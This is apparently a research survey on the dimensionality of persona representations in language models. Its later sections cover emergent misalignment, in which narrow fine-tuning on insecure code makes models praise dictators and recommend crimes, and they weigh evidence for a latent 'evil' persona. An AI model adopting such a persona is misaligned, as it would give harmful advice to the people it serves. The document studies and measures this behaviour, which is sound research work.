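For clean audio in the CTC model, the first PR and TwoNN values are 57 and 9.0, which means that the points spread over many directions but nearby points differ along only about nine dimensions. By the final layer, the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, and nearby points differ along slightly more dimensions. The PR fell and TwoNN rose in all 14 combinations of model and audio condition, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

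The paper interprets the results as variance concentrating while the underlying surface keeps its dimension. The PR fits this interpretation, but the TwoNN estimate rose by 37% for clean audio in the CTC model, which is a large increase if the dimension stayed the same. Without an estimate of the noise, it is hard to tell whether the surface gained dimensions or the noise grew relative to the distances between neighbours.

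Clustering could also explain the disagreement. The last layers of the CTC model convert sound into letters, and a simple classifier predicted the current letter from the activations with an accuracy of 0.81 at layer 15 and 0.99 at layer 17. If the activations gather into one cluster per letter, the few directions that separate the clusters account for more of the variance, and the PR falls. TwoNN then measures the dimension of the variation within a letter, which can rise at the same time. Computing both measures separately for each letter would test this. A persona cloud could change in the same way if training sorted the roles into a few types.

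### A checking procedure for persona clouds

A PR and a TwoNN estimate are compatible with several shapes, and a few inexpensive checks can rule some of them out.

1. **Prepare the points.** Use one vector per role, remove near-duplicates and subtract the mean. Report the number of personas $n$, the ambient dimension $D$ and which tokens went into each average. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging over positions lowered TwoNN estimates in an image-recognition network, so an estimate from role means is not comparable with one from single tokens.

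2. **Compare with an isotropic cloud.** For 275 random points that vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the PR is about 258 and TwoNN gives about 320. Personas with similar values have no detectable low-dimensional structure. Almost any real cloud will pass this test, so a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance eigenvalues as the personas is a more useful comparison. It is stretched in the same way but not curved. If TwoNN is clearly lower for the personas than for this cloud, then the personas are curved or clustered, or the list still contains near-duplicates.

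3. **Shuffle the role labels.** Reassign the responses to roles at random and recompute the role vectors. Shuffle only among answers to the same question, because otherwise the fake roles will also differ in which questions they answered. The variance that remains is roughly the variance due to noise. If the shuffled cloud has a quarter of the real cloud's variance, about a quarter of the real variance is noise. The shuffled cloud's PR is harder to use, since noise can have a higher or lower PR than the real differences between roles.

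4. **Plot both estimates against the number of personas.** Average over many random subsets of, say, 70, 140 and 275 roles. A PR that is still rising at 275 is probably too low. A flat TwoNN curve is less reassuring than it looks. For a round cloud in 50 dimensions, the estimate rises only from 29 to 31 between 275 and 1,000 points, so it seems to have settled at a value far below the truth. The PR rises from 42 to 48 over the same range.

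5. **Split the responses in half.** Compute two vectors for each role from separate sets of responses. Suppose a role's two vectors are typically 3 units apart and the nearest vectors of different roles, computed from all the responses, are 5 apart. Noise then contributes about 4.5 of the 25 units of squared distance between neighbouring roles, enough to inflate TwoNN by about 22%. An estimate of 12 would suggest a true value near 10. Splitting by system prompt instead shows how much the wording of the prompts contributes.

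6. **Repeat at every layer.** Comparing two layers can miss what happens between them. In the CTC model, the effective rank for clean audio fell from 186 at layer 15 to 118 at layer 16, then recovered to 137 at layer 17. A study that picks one layer should choose it before looking at the dimensions.

7. **Report both estimators.** Give the PR and TwoNN for the personas next to their values for the comparison clouds, with a range over repeated random draws. A TwoNN estimate of 9 beside a PR of 30 is a reason to look for curvature if the Gaussian cloud with the same eigenvalues gives 20, but not if it gives 9 as well.

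## Measurements of released models: how many dimensions personas occupy

Much of the evidence that personas occupy few dimensions comes from Lu and colleagues' map of 275 roles. They built it for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a few principal components accounted for most of the variance in each. Other groups report similarly small numbers for sets of 385, eight and five trait vectors. The figures are hard to compare directly because the studies use different measures and because five vectors can't span more than five dimensions.

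### The map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues computed the role vectors at the middle layer, subtracted their mean and ran PCA. Reaching 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma's 448 role vectors, 8 for Qwen's 463 and 19 for Llama's 377.

The number of vectors can't explain these differences, since Llama had the fewest vectors and needed the most components. The number of components does rise with model size, but three models from three companies are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training data or method.

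The counts also leave the participation ratio (PR) quite uncertain. For Gemma, four components for 70% of the variance is compatible with a PR from about 2 to 8. The range is about 2 to 16 for Qwen and about 2 to 39 for Llama. These ranges overlap, so Llama's role cloud could have a lower PR than Gemma's.

The component counts may have been lowered by including two vectors for some roles, one fully in-role and one somewhat in-role. At least 173 roles in Gemma, 188 in Qwen and 102 in Llama had both. If the two vectors usually differ in the same direction, that difference adds variance to a single component. For example, if the roles vary equally in 20 directions, 14 components are needed to explain 70% of the variance. If the difference between the two vectors adds a new direction with as much variance as the other 20 combined, only 9 are needed.

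Llama has the fewest such pairs and needs the most components, which fits this explanation. But Qwen has more pairs than Gemma and needs twice as many components, so the pairs can't fully explain the differences between models. Repeating the PCA with only the fully in-role vectors would show how much the pairs affect the number of components.

### What the components separate

Lu and colleagues compared components between models by computing the cosine similarity between each role vector and each component, then correlating these values across models. The correlation for the first component, which separates fantastical characters from Assistant-like roles, was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

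The second component is similar in Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89. It has *swarm* and *hive* at one end and *teenager* and *amateur* at the other, which Lu and colleagues read as collective versus individual. Gemma's second component has *chef* and *bartender* at one end and *synthesizer* and *theorist* at the other, and its correlation with those of the other two models is below 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama have a correlation of only 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to both.

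The agreement on the first component is good evidence that it isn't specific to one model. It is weaker evidence that the component would appear with different roles, because all three models received the same roles, system prompts and questions. The disagreement on later components is also ambiguous, because two models could share a ten-dimensional space but have different components within it, particularly if several components have similar variances. A fairer test would measure how well a role's positions on the first ten components in one model predict its positions in another.

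The default Assistant was not one of the 275 roles, so Lu and colleagues could check where it falls among them. They scaled each component so that its two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine, so it is extreme only on the first of these ten.

This result led them to define the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role to the default Assistant, which they used for their steering experiments. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in all three models, so the angle between them is less than 45 degrees. They aren't interchangeable, though, because up to about half of the axis's squared length may lie outside the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis for work on other models, since the first component of a new model might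 capture a different distinction.

When the same analysis was run on 240 traits, it took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama. No model required more components for traits than for roles. The trait components also agreed better across models, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three. The first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive.

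A possible reason for both differences is that roles bring their own subject matter. A *smuggler* and a *naturalist* differ in character, but they also talk about different things, and a mean over response tokens includes this vocabulary. A trait vector compares responses to the same questions with and without the trait, so topic should contribute less to the difference. If some of Llama's 19 components track topics, a richer set of characters isn't needed to explain the count. One could test this by asking the model to write about each role's subject in the model's ordinary voice, then removing the resulting topic directions from the role cloud.

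The persona components explain 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, but these figures are hard to judge without knowing how many components they include. A third of the variance would be impressive for the 4 to 19 components that explain 70% of the variance in the role cloud, but much less so for all 377 to 463. A useful baseline would be the share explained by the same number of leading components computed from the chat responses themselves, since no other set of that size can explain more.

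### Two axes from 385 traits

Geng and colleagues analysed more traits in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, at layer 20. The first principal component of their 385 trait vectors explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%.

These figures constrain the PR much more tightly than a threshold count does. The first two components alone limit it to at most about 5.4, and because no later component exceeds 10%, it must be at least about 4.4. Reaching 70% takes at least four components, which is consistent with the 4, 4 and 7 that Lu and colleagues found for their own traits.

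Geng and colleagues interpret the first component as intellectual competence, because scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and vague–precise load heavily on it. They interpret the second, which separates warm from cold and friendly from unfriendly, as social warmth. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found similar social and intellectual axes in 1968 when they analysed how people judged the similarity of trait words. The match is striking because the method extracts each trait separately and gives the model no information about which traits go together.

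However, human judgements did enter the procedure through the prompts, which named fictional characters whom volunteers had rated near one end of a scale. One prompt told the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. If people rate many of the same characters as both cunning and cold, the model will play those characters for both traits, which will make the two vectors more alike.

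Geng and colleagues checked this by leaving out the character names. For the 220 traits they could extract both ways, the correlation between the model's trait similarities and the human ones fell from 0.775 to 0.635. So most of the agreement remains without the names, although they contribute to it. The published variance shares come from the version with names.

The shares of variance also depend on the list of traits. If warmth and competence are at right angles and all trait vectors have the same length, a list with 200 warmth scales and 100 competence scales will give warmth twice as much variance as competence in any model. The list used here came from a public quiz and includes warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, sunny–gloomy and grumpy–cheery. When Geng and colleagues excluded pairs of near-synonyms, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.765 to 0.708, but this is weak evidence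 of how the variance would divide in a list without near-synonyms.

The two trait studies agree more on the number of dimensions than on what those dimensions represent. Lu and colleagues' first trait component separates calm and methodical from impulsive and edgy, and none of their first three components is a plain warmth axis in every model. The studies' different models and trait lists could each help explain this disagreement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single model and did not test whether that model uses this geometry.

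### Sets of eight and five vectors

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied eight styles of reasoning instead of characters. They based the styles on Alan Schoenfeld's theory that people solve problems in distinct episodes, such as reading, planning and verifying. In the *planner* style, for example, the model outlines an approach in advance, and in the *arbiter* style it commits to an answer. They built a trait vector for each style from one prompt that encourages it and one that discourages it.

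They call their measure effective rank, but it is the participation ratio of the squared singular values, apparently without centring. It ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across four models, out of a possible 8. They conclude that the eight vectors probably occupy a lower-dimensional space, but warn that the shared prompt template alone might have lowered the values.

The PR values mostly reflect how similar the vectors are. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had the highest PR, the average absolute cosine between two vectors was 0.27. Eight vectors of equal length with that average can't have an uncentred PR above 5.3. In Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which had the lowest PR, the average was 0.55, and the limit is 2.6. Some of this similarity is expected from the descriptions. Carrying out a calculation and checking one have a lot in common, and *solver* and *verifier* had an average absolute cosine of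 0.75.

The PRs may differ between models partly because they come from different layers. Herrmann and colleagues tested where steering worked best in each model and chose that layer for their vectors. This was layer 0 for Qwen, 23 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 9 for Phi-4-reasoning and 31 for Nemotron. If the PRs come from these layers, the highest is from the first layer of one model and the lowest is from a very late layer of another.

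Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, 2025) used only five vectors, one for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The first three components held 93.4% to 96.4% of the variance in the four models for which they report this figure. They take this as evidence that personality occupies a shared low-rank subspace, and they project their steering vectors onto that subspace.

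Five points have at most four components after centring. If the five vectors were at right angles and equally long, any three of those components would hold 75% of the variance. The 93–96% found here is higher, so the trait vectors do overlap, but the figure is less remarkable than it sounds because there are so few vectors.

If they centred the vectors, as PCA usually does, the result also depends on which end of each trait counts as high. Most people would consider a high score desirable on four of the traits but undesirable on neuroticism. Suppose half of each vector's squared length lies along a shared direction from bad to good and the other half along a direction of its own. The first component then holds 58% of the variance and the first three hold 86%. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, reverses one vector without changing the model. Centring then removes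 the shared direction, so the first component holds only 25% of the variance and the first three hold 75%.

The way the vectors were built complicates the comparison further. Bhandari and colleagues standardised the activations separately for each trait and layer, scaled each difference to unit length, and averaged the differences over layers with weights that varied by trait. The resulting directions may still work for steering, but their PCA doesn't describe the personas at any one layer.

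### The measurements side by side

The last column gives the results as PRs so that they can be compared. Herrmann and colleagues published theirs directly, and the others follow from the published counts or variance shares.

| Study | Model | Vectors | Mean subtracted? | Published measure | Value | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 448 role | Yes | Components for 70% | 4 | 2–8 |
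| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | 463 role | Yes | Components for 70% | 8 | 2–16 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 377 role | Yes | Components for 70% | 19 | 2–39 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 239 trait | Probably | Components for 70% | 4 | 2–8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | 240 trait | Probably | Components for 70% | 4 | 2–8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 240 trait | Probably | Components for 70% | 7 | 2–14 |
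| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 385 trait | Unclear | Share of first two | 59% | 4.4–5.4 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 trait | Apparently not | PR | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 8 trait | Apparently not | PR | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning | 8 trait | Apparently not | PR | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | 8 trait | Apparently not | PR | 1.85 | 1.85 |
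| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 5 trait | Unclear | Share of first three | 96.3% | 2.6 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 5 trait | Unclear | Share of first three | 96.4% | 2.5 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | 5 trait | Unclear | Share of first three | 95.9% | 2.5 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 5 trait | Unclear | Share of first three | 93.4% | 2.8 |

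The smallest sets have some of the lowest values, but this may be due to their size rather than to anything about reasoning styles or the Big Five. By the sample-size formula for the PR, eight random vectors from a cloud with a true PR of 5 would give about 3, and five vectors would give 2.5 or a little less. The values for the small sets therefore look much like those expected from small samples of a cloud such as Geng and colleagues'. The formula is only rough at these sizes, and the Big Five were not chosen at random, but the similarity means that these two studies add little to the estimate from 385 traits.

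A PR of around 5 is a reasonable guess for traits, given a model of this generation and a broad list of traits. The PR for roles is less certain, and the range for Llama is too wide to give a single figure.

Every value in the table comes from a linear method, so none of them can show whether a persona cloud is curved. The traits in Geng and colleagues' study form a stretched cloud, with 59% of the variance in two components, so TwoNN could well give a higher value than the participation ratio.

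### Layers and individual coordinates

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied where in the network personas are easiest to tell apart, which is a separate question from how many dimensions they occupy. They tested three 32-layer models on 14 personas, covering the Big Five, five ethical positions such as utilitarianism, and four political positions. For each persona, they recorded the last-token activations of at least 300 statements that fit it and 300 that did not, then measured how well the two groups separated after PCA.

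The separation was greatest in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the distance between the two groups for agreeableness grew from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31, though much of that growth could reflect larger activations in later layers. The silhouette score also rose, from 0.50 to 0.79, so the groups did separate more clearly. This score compares distances within and between groups, and it doesn't change if all the activations grow by the same factor.

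These results don't show that the middle layer was the wrong place to measure the role cloud. The model in this experiment read short statements and did not answer in character. Two groups can also separate perfectly along a single direction, regardless of how many directions a large set of personas would need. The best layer also depends on the criterion. Geng and colleagues found the best match with human trait judgements at layer 20, and *Where is the Mind?* cites steering experiments that worked best in central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones.

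Cintas and colleagues also looked for the coordinates that best identified each persona at the last layer of Llama 3. The five ethical positions shared 719 of the 4,096 coordinates, or 17.6%. The four political personas shared 9.4%, and the Big Five shared 7.6%. Each political persona had 84 to 227 coordinates that no other political persona used, compared with 15 to 57 for each ethical one. They conclude that the model stores political views in more distinct places than ethical views.

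The 719 shared coordinates could reflect one common direction or hundreds, because a single direction can have nonzero values in all 4,096 coordinates. The overlap also depends on how many coordinates the method selects for each persona. If it picked 70% of the coordinates at random for each of five personas, about 17% of all coordinates would appear in all five sets. Cosines between the personas' mean vectors would measure overlap better, because they don't depend on the choice of axes.

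### Answers have a dimension too

Researchers can apply the same measures to the answers a model gives in different personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* did this with 15 survey outcomes, so its participation ratio can't exceed 15, even if the activations behind the answers vary in hundreds of directions.

The dimension of personas' activations can be higher or lower than the dimension of their answers. Two personas may have quite different activations and still choose the same option on every question, perhaps because they differ only in tone. The layers after the measured one are nonlinear, so personas that lie along a single line at the middle layer could also give answers that vary in several independent ways. A low dimension in activations therefore doesn't guarantee uniform answers, and checking whether simulated survey respondents are too alike requires measuring the answers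 themselves.

### Does a low dimension make persona space real?

*Where is the Mind?* draws the strongest conclusion from Lu and colleagues' map. It proposes that persona vectors form a structured space and that a model's overall character at a given moment is a position in that space. It argues that a space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have little structure, so it treats the small number of components as support. It calls this evidence "promising but still limited" because the evidence comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

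The paper compares the 4 components that explain 70% of the variance in Gemma's role vectors with an activation space of 4,098 dimensions (probably a slip, since Gemma 2 27B has 4,608). The number of vectors gives a better comparison, because 448 vectors span at most 447 dimensions after centring. If they varied equally in all 447, it would take 313 components to reach 70% of the variance. For 448 random points spread evenly over the whole activation space, it would take about 250. Four is far below both figures, so the role vectors are not randomly spread.

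Ruling out randomness establishes little, however, because activations can have a low linear dimension for reasons unrelated to personas. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, for example, shuffled sentences had a low linear dimension at some layers of one small model because of a few outlier coordinates.

The measurements lack a comparison with instructions that don't assign a persona. One could ask the model the same 240 questions with 275 instructions about format, reading level or subject, and average the response activations for each instruction. If these averages also needed between 4 and 19 components, the low count would be a general property of averaged activations, not specific to personas. If they needed 100, the low count for personas would be much better evidence for a distinct persona space.

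A second difficulty is that components explaining 70% of the variance miss much of the distance between roles. If the remaining 30% applies equally to all roles, two roles with identical positions on Gemma's first four components will typically be 55% as far apart as two roles chosen at random, because distance scales with the square root of variance. The leading components describe broad types well, but the paper's claim that positions along a handful of directions distinguish different roles may not hold for roles as similar as a *poet* and a *playwright*.

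Herrmann and colleagues used the projections of activations onto their eight reasoning vectors to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The predictions were better than chance, but projections onto eight random directions did about as well. The researchers attribute much of the predictive signal to the general geometry of the activations. Projections onto a few named directions can therefore be informative for reasons other than the concepts in the names.

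Agreement between models is better evidence of real structure than the number of components is. Three companies trained Gemma, Qwen and Llama separately, yet the same contrast between Assistant-like and fantastical roles dominates in all three models. Geng and colleagues' match with human judgements is similar evidence for traits, since random variation would be very unlikely to produce it. Both results support the existence of a few shared axes, but they offer much less support for the idea that those axes form a complete coordinate system for character.

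*Where is the Mind?* also proposes that persona space contains separate stable regions, including one for the default Assistant and one for an "evil" persona that can emerge after narrow fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that a low dimension does not establish this and presents other evidence, such as how hard it is to bring a model back once a conversation has drawn it into the evil persona. PCA would help little even with many more roles, because a smooth cloud and a set of tight clusters can have exactly the same eigenvalues. A test for separate regions has to check whether activations are rarer between the proposed regions than inside them.

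## Before-and-after comparisons: does training shrink or expand the persona cloud?

Comparing a model's persona cloud before and after further training can show whether the personas change when the model's behaviour does. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison for models that had become broadly harmful. The participation ratio (PR) of the persona cloud fell in one study and rose in the other.

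Both studies concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples for eight selected questions, but only 6% for 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in just 2 of 12 open models.

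OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect through personas. A model learns from its training text to act like many types of people, some of them careless or misleading, and training on wrong answers in one area can bring out such a type everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in the activations that predicts whether a model will become misaligned. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, which suggests the harmful training had not erased the ordinary Assistant.

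### Persona directions exist before fine-tuning

This explanation only works if the model already represented such characters. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining, when a model learns to continue text. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and tested whether adding each vector to the activations made the model express the trait more.

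Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text and could miss earlier ones. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors already worked at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

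Early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, but their directions differed from the final ones. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so only about 9% of each vector's squared length lay along its later counterpart. That is far above chance, but the vectors could still have changed a lot during pretraining. Four vectors are too few to show how the dimension of a whole persona cloud changes over that period.

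Nadaf found shared persona structure in a chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sport. These subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 80%, so a large overlap isn't unique to personas. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

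Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that already has persona structure. It could move only the Assistant within that structure, or it could move or reshape the whole cloud.

### A lower participation ratio in Qwen3-235B

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning erodes the model's ability to keep personas apart, which they call persona-model collapse. The alternative explanation is reweighting, in which the personas stay intact but the model becomes more likely to adopt a worse one. Both can occur together.

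They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-235B on insecure code and, as a control, another on matched secure code. They computed the PR for 1,000 persona prompts at each of the model's 94 layers. At the last layer, the insecure model's PR was 10.5% below the original's. The secure model's PR also fell, by about 3.5%, so insecure code accounted for a further 7.0 percentage points.

Averaged over all the layers, the difference between the insecure and secure models was only 0.52 points. Most layers showed a small, uneven effect, with a clearer one near the end. An average difference of 5 points in the ten final layers would account for the whole average. The 10.5% fall is also a modest change of shape. If a cloud varies equally in five directions, doubling the variance in one of them lowers the PR from 5 to 4.5, a fall of 10%.

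The study had one training run per condition. Costa and Vicente recomputed the PR on 60 random draws of 80% of the personas, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of personas. Because the draws overlap so much, the intervals are only about half as wide as ordinary sampling intervals. As they acknowledge, this method does not capture variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same recipe typically varied by 5 points, a gap of 7 points between two single runs would not be surprising.

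Both fine-tunes also made the model's open-ended answers less coherent. GPT-4o rated their coherence at 98.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 51.2 after training on insecure code and 45.6 after training on secure code. Any change in the persona cloud could partly reflect this loss of coherence. However, the secure model was less coherent than the insecure one and its PR fell less, so incoherence alone is unlikely to explain the difference in PR.

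The behavioural evidence is broader, covering four model families. When answering a moral questionnaire in character, models fine-tuned on harmful data chose the ends of the scale more often and gave less consistent answers when the same persona was asked again. Costa and Vicente also report spikes in susceptibility, a measure of how much average ratings differ between personas. Larger differences between personas can accompany a lower PR if they grow mainly along one or two directions, such as general agreement or disagreement. In that case, "polarisation" would describe the change better than "collapse".

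### A higher participation ratio in smaller models

An exploratory study that appeared online in 2026 found the opposite. The researchers compared existing fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, most of them with emergent misalignment, with the chat models they came from. They used 48 to 200 roles per family and averaged activations over the responses in each role. The PR, effective rank and intrinsic dimension rose in every fine-tuned model. The researchers do not name their estimator of intrinsic dimension, so those values may not be comparable with TwoNN estimates.

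The dimension also rose in two control models that had not become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. One stayed aligned and coherent, while the other became incoherent because of a mismatch in prompt format. A higher dimension is therefore not in itself a sign of misalignment.

| | Costa and Vicente | Exploratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-235B | Three families, including models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters |
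| Personas | 1,000 descriptions | 48–200 roles, including the Assistant |
| Activations | Last token of the prompt | Average over responses |
| Layers | All 94, with the clearest effect at the end | All, with some main results from 70% depth |
| PR after harmful fine-tuning | 10.5% lower at the last layer | Higher in every model |
| PR after control fine-tuning | About 3.5% lower at the last layer | Higher in both models |

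### Most of the movement is a shift that the PR cannot register

Suppose that fine-tuning moves role $i$ from $v_i$ to

$$v_i' = v_i + s + e_i, \qquad \sum_i e_i = 0$$

where $s$ is the average movement of all the roles and $e_i$ is what remains for role $i$. Mean-centring removes $s$, however large it is, so the PR can register only the $e_i$.

In the exploratory study, $s$ accounted for most of the squared movement in each model, compared with about 1% for movements in random directions. No role moved against $s$. The PR therefore leaves out most of the change that fine-tuning made to these persona clouds.

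The aligned control shifted too, so a shared shift doesn't indicate misalignment. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, whose training ranged from risky financial advice to false facts about baking. For each, they averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this average to the activations made the models write text similar to their fine-tuning data, even on unrelated prompts.

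Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened these traces, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example has the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. The shared shift in a persona cloud could then partly reflect the training subject, such as finance or medicine, rather than a worse character.

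The exploratory study also steered against the shared shift, which reduced misalignment across the Qwen family. It did not work in Llama, where the shift and the difference between aligned and misaligned activations pointed in different directions. The Qwen result resembles other cases in which a single direction reverses misalignment, but the steering may work by undoing the fine-tuning in general. Minder and colleagues found that removing the average change made models fine-tuned on false facts worse at predicting their own training data.

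Different training runs also tend to move a model in similar ways. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) described each fine-tuned checkpoint by its drift along seven traits. One axis explained 36.9% to 77.9% of the variation in drift, depending on the model. This result compares training runs, so it doesn't show that all the personas within one model move together.

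After subtracting the shared shift, the exploratory study found that the largest principal component accounted for 17% to 54% of the remaining movement, compared with 1% to 3% in matched random data. So the $e_i$ have structure, but this structure could raise or lower the PR. Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of five directions, and the remaining movement adds variance 0.5 in a single direction, independently of where the roles started. The PR rises from 5 to 5.76 if that is a sixth direction, and falls to 4.84 if it is one of the original five.

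Some of this remaining movement comes from the Assistant, which often moved further than a typical role, away from its own end of the Assistant Axis. Within each family, the models in which it moved furthest were the most misaligned. This is consistent with reweighting, but each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. When the study compared a wider set of geometric measures with misalignment, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

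Movement of this kind could alone raise the PR. If the Assistant starts at the edge of the cloud and moves inwards, it reduces the variance along an axis that usually lies close to the first principal component. If a cloud has variances 3, 1 and 1, reducing the largest to 2 raises the PR from 2.27 to 2.67, even though the cloud has become smaller. One or two roles out of 48 would have a limited effect, and recomputing the PR without them would show its size.

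A rise in the participation ratio does not necessarily mean that the persona cloud has expanded. In the exploratory study's plots, some clouds seem to expand and others to contract.

### What could explain the disagreement

The PR also changed in opposite directions in the benign controls. Training on secure code lowered it at the last layer of Qwen3-235B, while the PR rose in both controls in the exploratory study. Harmful training content can't explain this difference, so at least part of the conflict between the two studies probably comes from how they trained or measured their models.

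Token position is a strong candidate. At the last token of a prompt, the original and fine-tuned models have processed the same text. Response averages are usually taken over text that each model generated itself, so the persona cloud also reflects what that text says. If fine-tuning makes the pirate talk about investments and the poet talk about medicine, the response cloud may gain dimensions even if the model represents the two characters as before.

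At the final layer, the model uses the last prompt token's vector to predict the first token of its response. If a fine-tuned model begins its answers in fewer ways, the PR at that layer could fall without any loss of detail about the personas. That would also explain why the effect is clearest near the end of the network. A simple test would be to compare the range of first tokens that the three versions of Qwen3-235B predict.

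Noise could also produce the rise. A response average depends on which responses the model happens to generate, while a prompt-token vector is essentially the same each time the prompt is run. More erratic responses after fine-tuning could therefore raise the PR of response averages without affecting that of prompt-token vectors. For example, if the true differences between roles have a PR of 5 and noise is spread thinly over many directions, increasing the noise from 5% to 15% of the total variance raises the measured PR from about 5.5 to almost 7. Noise would also raise the effective rank and most estimates of intrinsic dimension, as in the exploratory study. The remaining movement has a dominant component, which is evidence against evenly spread noise, but response noise can have dominant directions too.

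The findings may not conflict in the layers before the end. At 70% depth (about layer 66 of Qwen3-235B), Costa and Vicente describe a part of the network where the insecure and secure models differed little. A small difference between the models is compatible with a rise in both.

The persona sets differ in content as well as size. One persona in the questionnaire experiments was "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Representations of such descriptions vary with plants, mountains and professions, not just character. After training on code, a model might distinguish less sharply between some of those topics but still distinguish a kind person from a cruel one as well as before. Giving both sets of models the same descriptions, with and without their topic words, would separate the two effects.

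*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) predicts that fine-tuning lowers the PR when a network reuses and sharpens features from pretraining, and tests this in image-recognition networks. Any contraction may also depend on how close the prompts are to the training data. *Less is More* (2025) found that fine-tuning the text model RoBERTa on a set of dialogues lowered the local intrinsic dimension for those dialogues but hardly changed it for Wikipedia or Reddit text. Persona prompts are unlike insecure code, so fine-tuning on insecure code may contract the representations of that code without contracting those of persona prompts.

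Model size and training method could contribute. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, moved the activations towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved them away from it. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on the same kind of data had little effect.

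The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Costa and Vicente used LoRA, and most of the models in the exploratory study were also trained with it. The Gemma model, which was fully fine-tuned, also had a higher PR. Other training settings could still matter. Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3-235B with a learning rate 20 times higher than the one they later used for medical, financial and sports advice in other models, which may be one reason its coherence fell so far.

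Aneja, Mittal and colleagues offer a third answer in *Intrinsic Guardrails*. They mapped traits such as the Big Five, evil and sycophancy, and found that the geometry of these traits was highly stable between aligned models and harmful fine-tunes. The PR could still have changed modestly. In the earlier example, doubling one of five equal variances lowers the PR by 10%, but the pairwise inner products before and after would still have a correlation of about 0.95 for randomly placed personas.

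### An experiment that could decide

The easiest test is to swap the methods, computing response averages for the three versions of Qwen3-235B and prompt-token vectors for the smaller models. If the PR falls at the prompt token and rises for response averages within the same model, the disagreement comes from the measurement method. If each model keeps its original result under both methods, model size or training is the more likely cause.

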